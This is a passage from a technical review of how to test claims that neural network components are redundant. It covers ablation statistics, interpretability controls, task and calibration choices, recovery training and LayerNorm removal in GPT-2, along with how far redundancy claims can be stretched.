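The repeats also have to be independent. Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 examples per task from 1,000 prompt families of 50 questions each. If an ablation tends to break whole families, the examples contain much less information than 50,000 independent prompts would, and an interval that ignores this will be too narrow. Averaging within each family first avoids the problem. A claim about an architecture, rather than one trained model, also needs several models trained from different random seeds, with each model counting as one observation.

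### Seventy-two tests on an astronomy model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) applied many of these checks to AION-1, which estimates a galaxy's redshift, a guide to its distance. AION-1's predictions accounted for 86.9% of the variation in redshift (R² = 0.869) when it used only brightness measurements, and 93.1% when it also used images. Most of the improvement arose in the first layer, which has 12 attention heads.

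Head 1 looked the most important because probes could read a galaxy's spatial extent, or how widely its light is spread, better from it than from any other head. But zeroing it lowered R² by only 0.0005, with a 95% interval of 0.0002 to 0.0008. As in the 10,000-question example, the loss is detectable but would fall within even a margin of 0.001.

Zeroing Head 3 lowered R² by 0.052. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 heads on the full test set and on five groups of galaxies with different amounts of dust, for 72 tests in all. If no head mattered, three or four of these tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. After a Holm correction, Head 3 was the only head with a significant effect in all six sets of galaxies. R² fell by almost the same amount when they retrained the part of the model that reads out the redshift, including once on a new split of the data. It fell by more, 0.099,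 when they replaced the head's output with its mean.

Head 3 is also a positive control for Head 1, because it shows that the same test can detect a loss in the same layer. To check their code, Zhang and colleagues also pasted Head 1's output back into the model for 320 galaxies, and the predictions did not change.

They also tested the heads jointly by replacing the outputs of all heads in the layer except Head 3 with their averages, and R² fell by only 0.0025. Backups among the other ten heads therefore can't explain Head 1's small effect, although Head 3 or a later layer could still compensate for Head 1.

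The model can do this task without head 1, but it still relies on the information about spatial extent that head 1 carries. A probe could still read spatial extent from the other 11 heads. When Zhang and colleagues erased the direction for spatial extent from the first layer's output, the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the encoder fell by 0.054. A control eraser, fitted to shuffled labels, lowered it by only 0.011. Spatial extent could be read again almost immediately after the erasure, so this test probably understates how much the model uses it.

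### Necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani, whose comparison of zero and mean ablation came up earlier, also built a random control into their measure of a circuit's importance:

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched to the circuit's components in number and type. If the model scores 80% intact, 20% without the circuit and 60% without the control set, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. Each circuit was chosen on 1,000 examples and tested on 200 others.

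Their second measure, the specificity gap, is the loss on a task from removing its own circuit minus the average loss on that task from removing the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, the gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how they found the circuits, so removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. For circuits made of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

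The neuron circuits, however, were much less consistent. With the first method, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLPs that mattered for an individual example, but only 3.9% of the neurons. A test that removes a task's neuron circuit may therefore leave in place most of the neurons that matter for a given prompt.

Neither measure can show that a circuit is dispensable. If removing the circuit and removing the control both cut accuracy from 80% to 10%, the necessity is 0, yet the model needs the circuit. Low necessity means only that removing the circuit does no more damage than removing a random set of the same size. An engineer needs to compare the accuracy lost by removing the circuit with a margin of acceptable loss. On 200 questions with the churn from the earlier example, the 90% interval would extend about 2.7 points either side of the estimate, which is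 far too wide for a margin of one point.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem, since researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights. In their own example, a probe on the activations of an untrained copy of BERT could predict whether a film review was positive.

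They propose running the same analysis on many copies of the model with random weights and counting how often the result is at least as strong. The p-value has the same form as Kadir and Sonntag's. When Méloux and colleagues compared BERT with 20 random copies, every layer of the trained model predicted the reviews' sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

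They consider this a low bar, because beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. They trace the deeper problem to a lack of identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. If either of two pathways can produce a behavior, a circuit containing either one alone passes the usual tests. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help with this. They recommend that researchers specify which interventions an explanation should predict and report how uncertain they are about the explanation as a whole.

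An equivalence test can make layers look redundant in a model that has no ability to lose. An untrained language model answers multiple-choice questions at chance, and it still does so after any of its layers is removed. With enough questions, every layer would pass the test. Detecting this problem requires a positive control or a check that the intact model scores above chance.

Men and colleagues calculated that adjacent deep layers have similar activations even with random weights, so a researcher who cites this similarity as evidence of redundancy should also compute it for untrained copies of the same architecture.

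A trained model that fails to beat the random copies may still differ from them. With 20 copies, the p-value rises to 0.095 if just one matches the trained model. BERT's later layers were further ahead of the random copies, and a larger comparison might have found a difference there.

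## On which tasks must the reduced model be tested?

An ablation gives evidence only about the behaviors that the experimenter measured. Researchers usually test pruned models on multiple-choice questions, but a model can pass a careful equivalence test on these and still be unable to write a working program.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

In most multiple-choice tests, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write any text. The model can get much worse at predicting text and still score well, as long as the right option is still the most probable.

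Errors matter more in a written answer, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose one wrong step ruins an answer and errors are independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step answer correctly 37% of the time. At 98% per step, this falls to 13%. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it shows why a small drop in accuracy per token can make many more answers wrong.

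*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* compares two ways of removing nine layers from Qwen3-8B. One version, pruned to keep perplexity on web text low, had an average perplexity of 32 on three collections of text. The other, pruned to keep right answers ahead of wrong ones on commonsense questions, had a perplexity of about 54,000, so it could hardly predict text. Yet the two versions scored similarly on six multiple-choice tests, averaging 54.7% and 53.3%. The intact model scored 74.1%, and guessing would give about 38%.

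Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, compared how removing layers affects short and long answers. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B by cosine score, its MMLU accuracy fell slowly. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. After they removed two layers, every answer they checked for loops repeated some long passage at least ten times, compared with 10% of the intact model's answers. Fine-tuning on worked solutions stopped nearly all of this repetition but did not restore the original accuracy.

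### Recovery on classification and generation

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether recovery training closes the gap. They removed about 25% of the layers from four models, had each intact model answer a large set of instructions, and trained its pruned version on those answers. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the instructions. The table shows the share of the intact model's score that each pruned model kept when the removed layers were chosen by cosine score. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and XSUM is a set of news articles to summarize. The generative average also includes two programming tests.

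| Model | Seven classification tests | Four generative tests | GSM8K | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 86.1% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how much classification performance was kept. The classification tests offer two or four options, so a model that only guessed would keep about half of Llama's score, while guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K. Counting only the score above guessing, Llama kept roughly 84% of its classification performance, which is still well above 63.4%.

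General instructions might be the wrong training data for math, so Shrestha and colleagues had each intact model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the weights of its pruned version on them. Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5% (79.3% when intact), and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% when intact). Mistral's reached 11.3% (46.1% when intact), but only 42.6% of its training solutions were correct. For Qwen and Llama, 94.3% and 86.0% were correct, so incorrect solutions can't explain most of their shortfall.

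Different training can raise these scores. Llama scored higher on GSM8K after training on the general instructions (60.1%) than after training on GSM8K itself. Mistral reached 28.5% when reinforcement learning followed the general training. The experiments show that a pruned model can stay well below the original after a reasonable attempt at recovery, but they don't show that recovery is impossible.

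### Arithmetic and brackets

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral, one at a time. A few removals had little effect, including those of some early layers in Qwen and some deep layers in Llama. Others sharply reduced performance in math and programming, and the depth of these layers varied between models. Summarization scores stayed stable unless the removal damaged the model's writing in general.

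That stability doesn't extend to larger removals. Mistral kept at most 11% of its XSUM score after a quarter of its layers were removed, whichever selection rule and training data the researchers used. The choice of layers matters too. After recovery training, Llama kept 97.7% of its XSUM score when the two removed layers were chosen by cosine score, but only 3.7% when they came from the end of the model.

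Repetitive text explains some of the failures, but in Qwen and Llama the writing remained largely intact near several of the sharp drops in math and programming. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tested arithmetic without extended writing. They asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", and checked whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability as its first token. They also let Qwen write out an answer to the same problems.

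| Qwen2.5-7B | First token correct | Written answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| A quarter of layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After recovery training | 74% | 59% |

Accumulated errors can't be the only cause, because accuracy on the first token fell by 59 points. Writing out the answer lowered accuracy by 15 or 16 points at every stage, so pruning did not increase that loss on these short problems. Pruning may still lower accuracy more on longer solutions.

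Arithmetic explains only some of the recovered Qwen's additional failures on GSM8K, and most came from faulty reasoning. A language model sorted 100 wrong answers from the intact model and 100 from the recovered one. Errors of logic alone barely changed, from 67 to 66, while errors involving arithmetic rose from 15 to 28. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize the rise in arithmetic errors. But the recovered model gets about 71% of GSM8K wrong, compared with about 11% for the intact one. Per 100 questions, errors of logic alone therefore rose from about 7 to 47, and errors involving arithmetic from about 2 to 20.

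Programming requires correct syntax as well as correct reasoning, and pruned models often closed a square bracket with a round one. On 200 Python expressions that were each missing one closing bracket, the intact Qwen supplied the right one 85% of the time. The pruned model did so 40% of the time, and recovery training raised this only to 49.5%.

Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a publicly released version of Llama 3.1-8B with half of its layers removed. Its developers had trained it on about 94 billion tokens after pruning, far more than any of the recovery runs above used. After further training on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on a programming test, which are 49.2% and 34.3% of the original model's scores. It also remained poor at single-digit arithmetic. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because Minitron lost more layers,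 the layers were chosen differently, and it was trained on different data. The public release also lacks the math, programming and instruction training after which its developers reported better results.

### The text used to choose the layers

Data also matters before the final test, because the text on which engineers score the layers, called calibration data, can change the ranking. Wang and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B by cosine score, first using books and then using math problems. The five layers that looked most dispensable were 20, 17, 21, 18 and 2 on the books, but 2, 3, 1, 5 and 17 on the math. The rankings for a second reasoning model also differed between the two datasets. In Llama 3.1-8B, four of the five layers that looked most dispensable were the same on both.

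In *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) tested whether ranking layers on math prompts protects math performance when the lowest-ranked layers are removed. They used two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and scored the layers on math prompts and on other prompts, such as requests for captions. After removing the lowest-ranked layers, they gave every pruned model the same short fine-tuning.

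In the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on photographed homework was 40.5% with all layers intact, 28.2% after removing 10% of the layers by the math ranking, and 24.7% after removing 10% by the non-math ranking. With the math ranking, scores on four of the five general tests stayed within 5% of the original, so someone who ran only those four would have missed the 30% relative drop in math accuracy. The score on the fifth test, which covers chart reading, fell by about 60%, but Khaki and colleagues attribute this mainly to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also lowered the intact model's score considerably.

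The advantage of matching the domain disappeared with 25% of the layers removed, when the non-math ranking preserved math slightly better in both models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing 10% of the layers at random beat using the math ranking on both math tests, and CKA did best. The domain changed which layers looked dispensable, but scoring layers on the target domain did not reliably find the right ones to remove.

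Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of calibration data in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, where they removed 60% of Llama 3.1-8B's individual weights. They varied the calibration text while using the same pruning method, and measured how much of each ability remained.

| Calibration text | General language | Commonsense | Programming | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
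| Web text | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Math problems | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mostly code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Commonsense tests can make the choice of calibration text look unimportant. Some studies of layer removal report small effects. In *Ghosted Layers* (2026), switching from web text to Wikipedia changed average accuracy on nine commonsense tests by at most 1.09 points, and *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) also found that the choice of dataset made little difference. But *Ghosted Layers* compared two general collections of text using a commonsense average, and Xu and colleagues also saw little change on commonsense. *NIRVANA* (2025), which removes whole neurons and heads, treats the choice as critical but found that the quality, diversity and amount of the data did not consistently predict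 the result. Layers may well be less sensitive to calibration than individual weights, but commonsense tests alone can't establish that.

### Losses that an average conceals

A single overall score can hide a serious failure, even on the right task. Suppose that 1% of the images in a test show a rare disease, and pruning lowers accuracy on them from 90% to zero. Overall accuracy falls by 0.9 points, which is within a one-point margin. Reporting the rare class separately would reveal the loss, but detecting smaller losses requires more data. A 10,000-image test would contain only 100 examples of the disease. With the churn from the earlier equivalence example, the 90% interval for that class would extend almost four points on either side of the estimate.

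*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Hooker and colleagues that compressing models amplified errors on underrepresented groups. Later studies had mixed results, and some found that moderate compression made models fairer. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) shows a related pattern in small image classifiers. Accuracy on the five hardest of 100 classes was 10% in the smallest models and 53% in the largest, while accuracy on the easiest classes changed much less. Those models differed in size from the start, so this doesn't show that removing components has the same effect.

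Wu and colleagues compared three language models with versions that had fewer layers, fewer weights, or less precise weights. After Llama 3.1-8B lost 15% of its layers, its preference for gender stereotypes hardly changed on average, but it rose by about 7 points on examples about men and fell by about 9 on examples about women. Mildly compressed models gave wrong answers to 22–35% of the factual questions that the original models had answered correctly.

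On one set of factual questions, the compressed models usually lost a larger share of their accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones, although they still answered more questions about well-known subjects correctly. The pattern was less consistent on a second set. Testing only the cases that seem most fragile can therefore miss larger losses elsewhere.

Averages across tasks can also hide changes. When Shrestha and colleagues gave the pruned Qwen about ten times as much recovery training, its average generative score rose only from 46.8% to 48.0% of the original model's. But its GSM8K score rose from 32.9% to 53.6%, while its score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 26.1% and its summarization score from 86.1% to 71.5%.

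Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that compression can make models less trustworthy, so a compressed model that keeps its accuracy may still have lost safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests.

### When narrow tests are enough

An engineer could reply that a model with one job needs only the tests for that job. A company might use a model only to sort support emails into 12 categories, and never show its text to anyone. It doesn't matter whether that model can still solve competition problems. Removing a quarter of Llama's layers made it generate text about 1.3 times as fast, and the company might accept a small loss of accuracy for a similar speedup. Specializing can also help with the job itself. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, calibrating mostly on code preserved more programming ability than the equal mix did, but less math ability.

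This is a good argument if the surrounding software actually restricts what the model receives and what it has to produce. The test should then use a fresh sample of real emails, score the output in the form the service uses, and report the important categories separately. If the company starts receiving emails in a new language, the old result doesn't cover them.

The argument is much weaker for a chatbot or a general coding assistant, because users decide what it has to do. Even a request that sounds narrow can depend on several abilities. A program to calculate loan repayments needs correct syntax and math, and the code-calibrated Llama kept only 21.8% of its math ability. A programming test that mostly covers text manipulation might not reveal that loss.

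## Does retraining change which components can be removed?

Researchers use "ablation" for two experiments that answer different questions. In interpretability, it usually means removing a component from a finished model and testing the model straight away. In papers that propose a new architecture, it often means training a second model that never had the component. Engineers who prune models often remove a component and then train the model further.

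- **Ablation without training:** does the trained model use this component now?
- **Recovery training:** can the model recover after losing it?
- **Training from scratch:** would a model trained without the component from the start do as well?

Unlike self-repair, recovery training changes the model's weights.

Retraining can change whether a component can be removed, even in a very simple model. Suppose one component adds 5 to every total, and a later unit fires only above 5.5. Deleting the component breaks the model, but a little training can lower the unit's threshold to 0.5, and then the model works again. A model trained without the component would learn the lower threshold from the start. Removing other components would give different results.

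| What the component does | Ablated, no training | After recovery training | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to every total | fails | works | works |
| Provides the only route from an earlier word that determines the answer | fails | fails | fails |
| Keeps activations stable early in training, then does nothing | works | works | training fails |

Ablation alone can't distinguish a component that supplies a constant from one that provides the only route to the earlier word. It would also make the stabilizing component look unnecessary to someone designing the next model.

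### Removal and retraining in a genome-labeling network

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) measured how much the results of ablation and training from scratch can differ. In the main task, a network had to label each of 4,096 positions on simulated chromosomes of mixed ancestry with the population it came from, out of two. The network had nine stacked convolutional blocks, which combine information from nearby positions. The convolutions span 9 positions with only the first block and 2,049 with all nine. As in a transformer, each block adds its output to its input.

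Tian deleted the eight blocks that extend a network's reach from networks that were already trained, and separately trained networks that had only the first block. Deleting the blocks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, 8.3 times the 4.2-point loss from training without them. On real human genetic sequences, deleting them lowered accuracy by 29.2 points, 16.1 times the 1.8-point loss from training without them.

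Tian traces the disagreement to the normalization layers inside each block, which subtract a mean from the activations and divide by their standard deviation. These networks computed both statistics along the whole sequence, so every position received a summary of all the others. The summary was very informative because labels rarely switched along a sequence. If nearly all of a sequence comes from one population, a network that can identify that population from the summary can label nearly every position correctly without other information from distant positions.

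Deleting the eight blocks also deleted their normalization layers, which were part of this shared path. The first block has its own normalization, but its weights were trained only in combination with the other blocks. A network trained with one block learns to get the summary from the normalization it has.

To test this explanation, Tian changed only which values the normalization uses to compute its statistics. The losses below are in percentage points, at one difficulty level.

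| Normalization | Whole-sequence summary at test time? | Loss from ablation | Loss from training without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Within each position | no | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Along the sequence in training, fixed constants at test time | no | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence | yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence and across channels | yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

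These results are strong evidence that newly trained networks can replace most of the blocks' contribution through normalization. They are weaker evidence that cutting the shared path caused the ablation loss, because ablation did just as much damage in networks without that path. In every row, ablation lowered accuracy by at least 41 points, to below 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. The remaining weights may have been unable to work on their own. Training the ablated networks further would show how quickly they could learn to use the normalization they still had.

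Tian concludes that ablation overstates what the blocks contribute, which is right if the question is whether the architecture needs them. But the trained networks did depend on the blocks, so an engineer who deleted them without further training would lose the 35 points.

Ablation alone would also misleadingly suggest that harder tasks rely much more on distant context. When Tian removed only the blocks with the longest reach, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest. With training from scratch, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

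The effect depends on long runs of the same label, and it nearly disappeared when the label switched about ten times per sequence. Transformer language models usually normalize each token position separately, so they don't have this path. For networks that do have it, Tian recommends repeating the comparison with normalization within each position, which takes one more training run.

### Retraining after removing pixels

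Researchers had already found a similar disagreement when removing parts of the input. Attribution methods score how much each pixel matters to an image classifier's decision. The usual test was to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, also blanked out the highest-scoring pixels in the training images and trained new classifiers from scratch on those images.

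Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with an average color reduced an existing classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. Retraining on images altered in the same way brought accuracy to 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the classifier, not because the remaining pixels held too little information.

Retraining also overturned the ranking of attribution methods. Three common methods had seemed to find important pixels, but after retraining, removing those pixels did less damage than removing random ones. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better than random selection.

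Hooker and colleagues illustrate the case for retraining with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 numbers carry information about the answer. As the other 12 were removed, a model fitted to all 16 soon performed worse, but a refitted model did not until the informative numbers were removed too. They treat the early damage as misleading. However, all 16 numbers contained noise from a shared source, so the original model could use the 12 to cancel noise in the other four. It probably did rely on them, even though a refitted model performed just as well without them.

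Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) later pointed out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that retraining can mislead too, because the new classifier can learn from the shape of the gap left by the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and the attribution method correctly selects the object's pixels. The new classifier can still get the answer from the position of the blank area, so the pixels look unimportant. Rong and colleagues instead fill the gap with values that are hard to tell from their surroundings. They found that skipping retraining then didn't significantly change the results.

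Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the maps' scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. One likely reason is that blurring the maps leads to the removal of compact regions, which a classifier can't easily reconstruct from neighboring pixels. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained classifier with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Accuracy after retraining therefore measures how much useful information remains in the images, and the original model may not have used that information.

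### Training the smaller architecture from scratch

A pruned architecture can sometimes perform as well when trained from random weights as it does after recovery training, so a pruned model's good performance may not depend on the weights that survived. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. In one ImageNet experiment, the original network's accuracy was 73.3%. A pruned version reached 72.6% after recovery training, and the same architecture reached 73.0% when trained from scratch for longer. Results were similar for other methods that removed whole channels or larger parts. When they pruned individual weights, however, training from scratch fell short on ImageNet.

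Liu and colleagues concluded that the weights left after pruning usually had little value for the small network, and that pruning was sometimes useful mainly for finding a good architecture. But *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports the opposite result for pruning whole filters, the units of a convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues had given their pruned ImageNet models 20 epochs of recovery training at a low learning rate. With 90 epochs and a better learning-rate schedule, the pruned models did better than those trained from scratch. The comparison therefore depends on how well researchers do each kind of training.

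Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, repeated the comparison with language models. They trained a model with the Llama 3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion. They also trained the smaller architectures from scratch, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of language, science and common sense for three of their pruning methods.

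| What they removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

With an equal token budget, starting from the surviving weights clearly helped, although the advantage almost vanished when only two of the 32 layers remained. With 250 billion tokens, the new models overtook the pruned ones in the first two rows, but models pruned by two other methods that remove whole parts kept a small lead.

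The comparison at 50 billion tokens is the relevant one for an engineer who already has the large model, since they don't need to train it again. For someone starting without a large model, the 250-billion-token column is more relevant. Neither comparison includes the math and programming tests on which pruned models often recover poorly.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before each part of GPT-2 reads it and again before the output, shows how much the route to removal can matter. For a vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

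LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β,

where γ and β are learned values for each coordinate. The neighboring weights can absorb everything except the division by σ, because σ differs from token to token.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced LayerNorm's σ with a fixed average. Making every replacement in GPT-2 small at once broke the model beyond repair, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Choosing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. When Heimersheim made the replacements gradually, with training in between, the loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but recovered, and the best model finished with a loss of 3.000 on web text.

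Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 small slightly worse than it would otherwise have been. After recovery training, the model without LayerNorm had a lower loss than the original's 3.095, but that training used the same kind of text as the test. A copy that received the same amount of training with LayerNorm intact reached an even lower loss of 2.966.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 and found the same pattern of losses on web text.

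| GPT-2 size | Original | Further training, LayerNorm intact | Further training, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Training the models for longer did not close the gap between the last two columns.

The models without LayerNorm changed in other ways that the recovered loss on web text did not show. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was close to the original's, so a very small number of passages caused the high average. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

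Recovery training changed which other components mattered. Baroni and colleagues tested three neurons in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP that help regulate its confidence through LayerNorm. Replacing any of these neurons' activations with its mean raised the loss in the original model. The effect was smaller after further training with LayerNorm intact, and it disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. An engineer who listed the dispensable neurons before removing LayerNorm would therefore need to test them again afterwards.

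In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) faded out the normalization layers together instead of one by one. Their version of GPT-2 XL, which kept only the final LayerNorm, had a loss of 2.53 on The Pile. Removing the other LayerNorms therefore did not have to produce the extreme loss of 130.

Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, in which normalization was active at first and then faded out. Removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7–1.5%. The final normalization fixes the size of the last vector, so the model can't lower its loss just by making that vector longer and its predictions more confident. When they removed it as well, they needed an extra training penalty to keep the vector from growing.

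Even these models used normalization early in training, so they don't show that a model can be trained without it from the start. Baroni and colleagues expect that to be possible only for small language models. The finished GPT-2 therefore needs LayerNorm unless it is gradually retrained to work without it, and large models may still need LayerNorm for their initial training.

### A behavior that survived ablation but not training

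Recovery training is meant to restore a behavior, but training with a component switched off can also remove one. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained language models on insecure code that carried warnings not to use it. Despite the warnings, the models wrote insecure code in 76.7% of their answers after training, up from 16.7% before.

Enkhbayar picked out four SAE latents that were more active when a model wrote insecure code. Setting them to zero while the model generated answers had little effect, and 88% of the answers were still insecure. After fine-tuning with the same latents held at zero, the rate fell to 0%, with a modest loss of general programming ability.

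Enkhbayar infers that other parts of the model compensated for the missing latents until training changed the weights. But the results would look the same if the latents had no effect on the behavior and fine-tuning alone removed it. Repeating the fine-tuning with no latents switched off, and again with random ones switched off, would distinguish these explanations. Without those controls, the drop to 0% shows that the combined procedure worked, but not that the four latents contributed to the behavior.

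### Choosing the experiment

The right experiment depends on what someone plans to do with the result.

| Decision | Experiment | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a component and use the model as it is | Ablate it and test without training | The intact model |
| Delete it and train the model further | Carry out the planned recovery training, then test | The intact model, with and without the same extra training |
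| Leave it out of the next model | Train several models from scratch without it | Models trained with it on the same budget |
| Explain how the current model works | Ablate it without training | The intact model and matched controls |

After recovery training, a pruned model can be compared with the untouched original to see whether users would lose anything, and with an unpruned copy that had the same extra training to measure the effect of the removal itself. GPT-2 without LayerNorm does no worse than the original on web text, but slightly worse than the retrained copy.

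A good score after recovery training doesn't show that the removed component was redundant or idle, because the rest of the model may have learned to do essential work that the component used to do. Measuring the loss after removal but before retraining helps distinguish these cases. If the loss rises sharply with a suitable replacement value and retraining brings it back down, the model depended on the component and then adapted. If the loss barely rises on the relevant tasks, the component was already dispensable for them. Before removing more components, an engineer should repeat the ablations on the recovered model, because retraining may have changed which components can compensate for others.

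## What does a redundancy claim permit before removal?

A redundancy claim justifies only the removal that someone has tested. Resemblance between two layers is enough to justify an experiment, but replacing a working model requires much more evidence. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The component resembles others, or barely changes its input | Recordings that give the same result on new text | Putting it on a shortlist for ablation |
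| It is dispensable alone | One ablation with a stated replacement value and an equivalence margin | Saying that the model can do the tested task without it |
| It is dispensable together with the other parts to be removed | An ablation of the whole set at once | Building the reduced model |
| The reduced model can do its job | Tests of the edited copy on the deployment's tasks, with important categories reported separately | A trial with users, with the original ready to restore |
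| The result holds | The same tests after any recovery training, on data that nobody used to choose the parts | Replacing the original |

Each claim can be worded accurately, but it is easy to overstate. The layers and numbers in these sentences are invented.

| Justified | Overstated |
|---|---|
| On this web text, layer 12 turns the residual stream by 3 degrees on average. | Layer 12 does almost nothing. |
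| Deleting layer 12 alone costs less than one point on MMLU. | Layer 12 is redundant. |
| Deleting layers 12, 17 and 23 together costs less than one point on MMLU. | The model has three spare layers. |
| Without those layers, the model stays within one point on our customers' questions. | The smaller model is as good as the original. |
| After recovery training, it stayed within one point on the next month's questions. | The model never needed those layers. |

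Published papers sometimes use the stronger wording. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, argue that deep attention layers learn to suppress their own output and "can be safely removed". They removed up to 40% of the attention layers from language models, and average accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing layers at random did far more damage. This is good evidence that the chosen layers can be removed together with little loss on those tests. But removing 16 of the 40 attention layers in the first version of LLaMA-13B raised its perplexity from about 5.1 to 6.9, which may be too much for some uses.

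A redundancy claim should also name the task. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing about 61% of the attention heads in GPT-2 XL, chosen to preserve its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16, but the number of memorized sequences that the model reproduced in one test fell from 5,590 to 315. The perplexity test did not reveal this drop, which a developer worried about leaks of training data would welcome but someone who needs exact quotations would not.

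### Why separately safe removals may be unsafe together

Small losses can add up to a large one. If removing any one of five layers lowers the score by 0.3 points, each layer passes a one-point margin, but removing all five would lower the score by 1.5 points even if they didn't interact. Interactions can make the total loss much larger.

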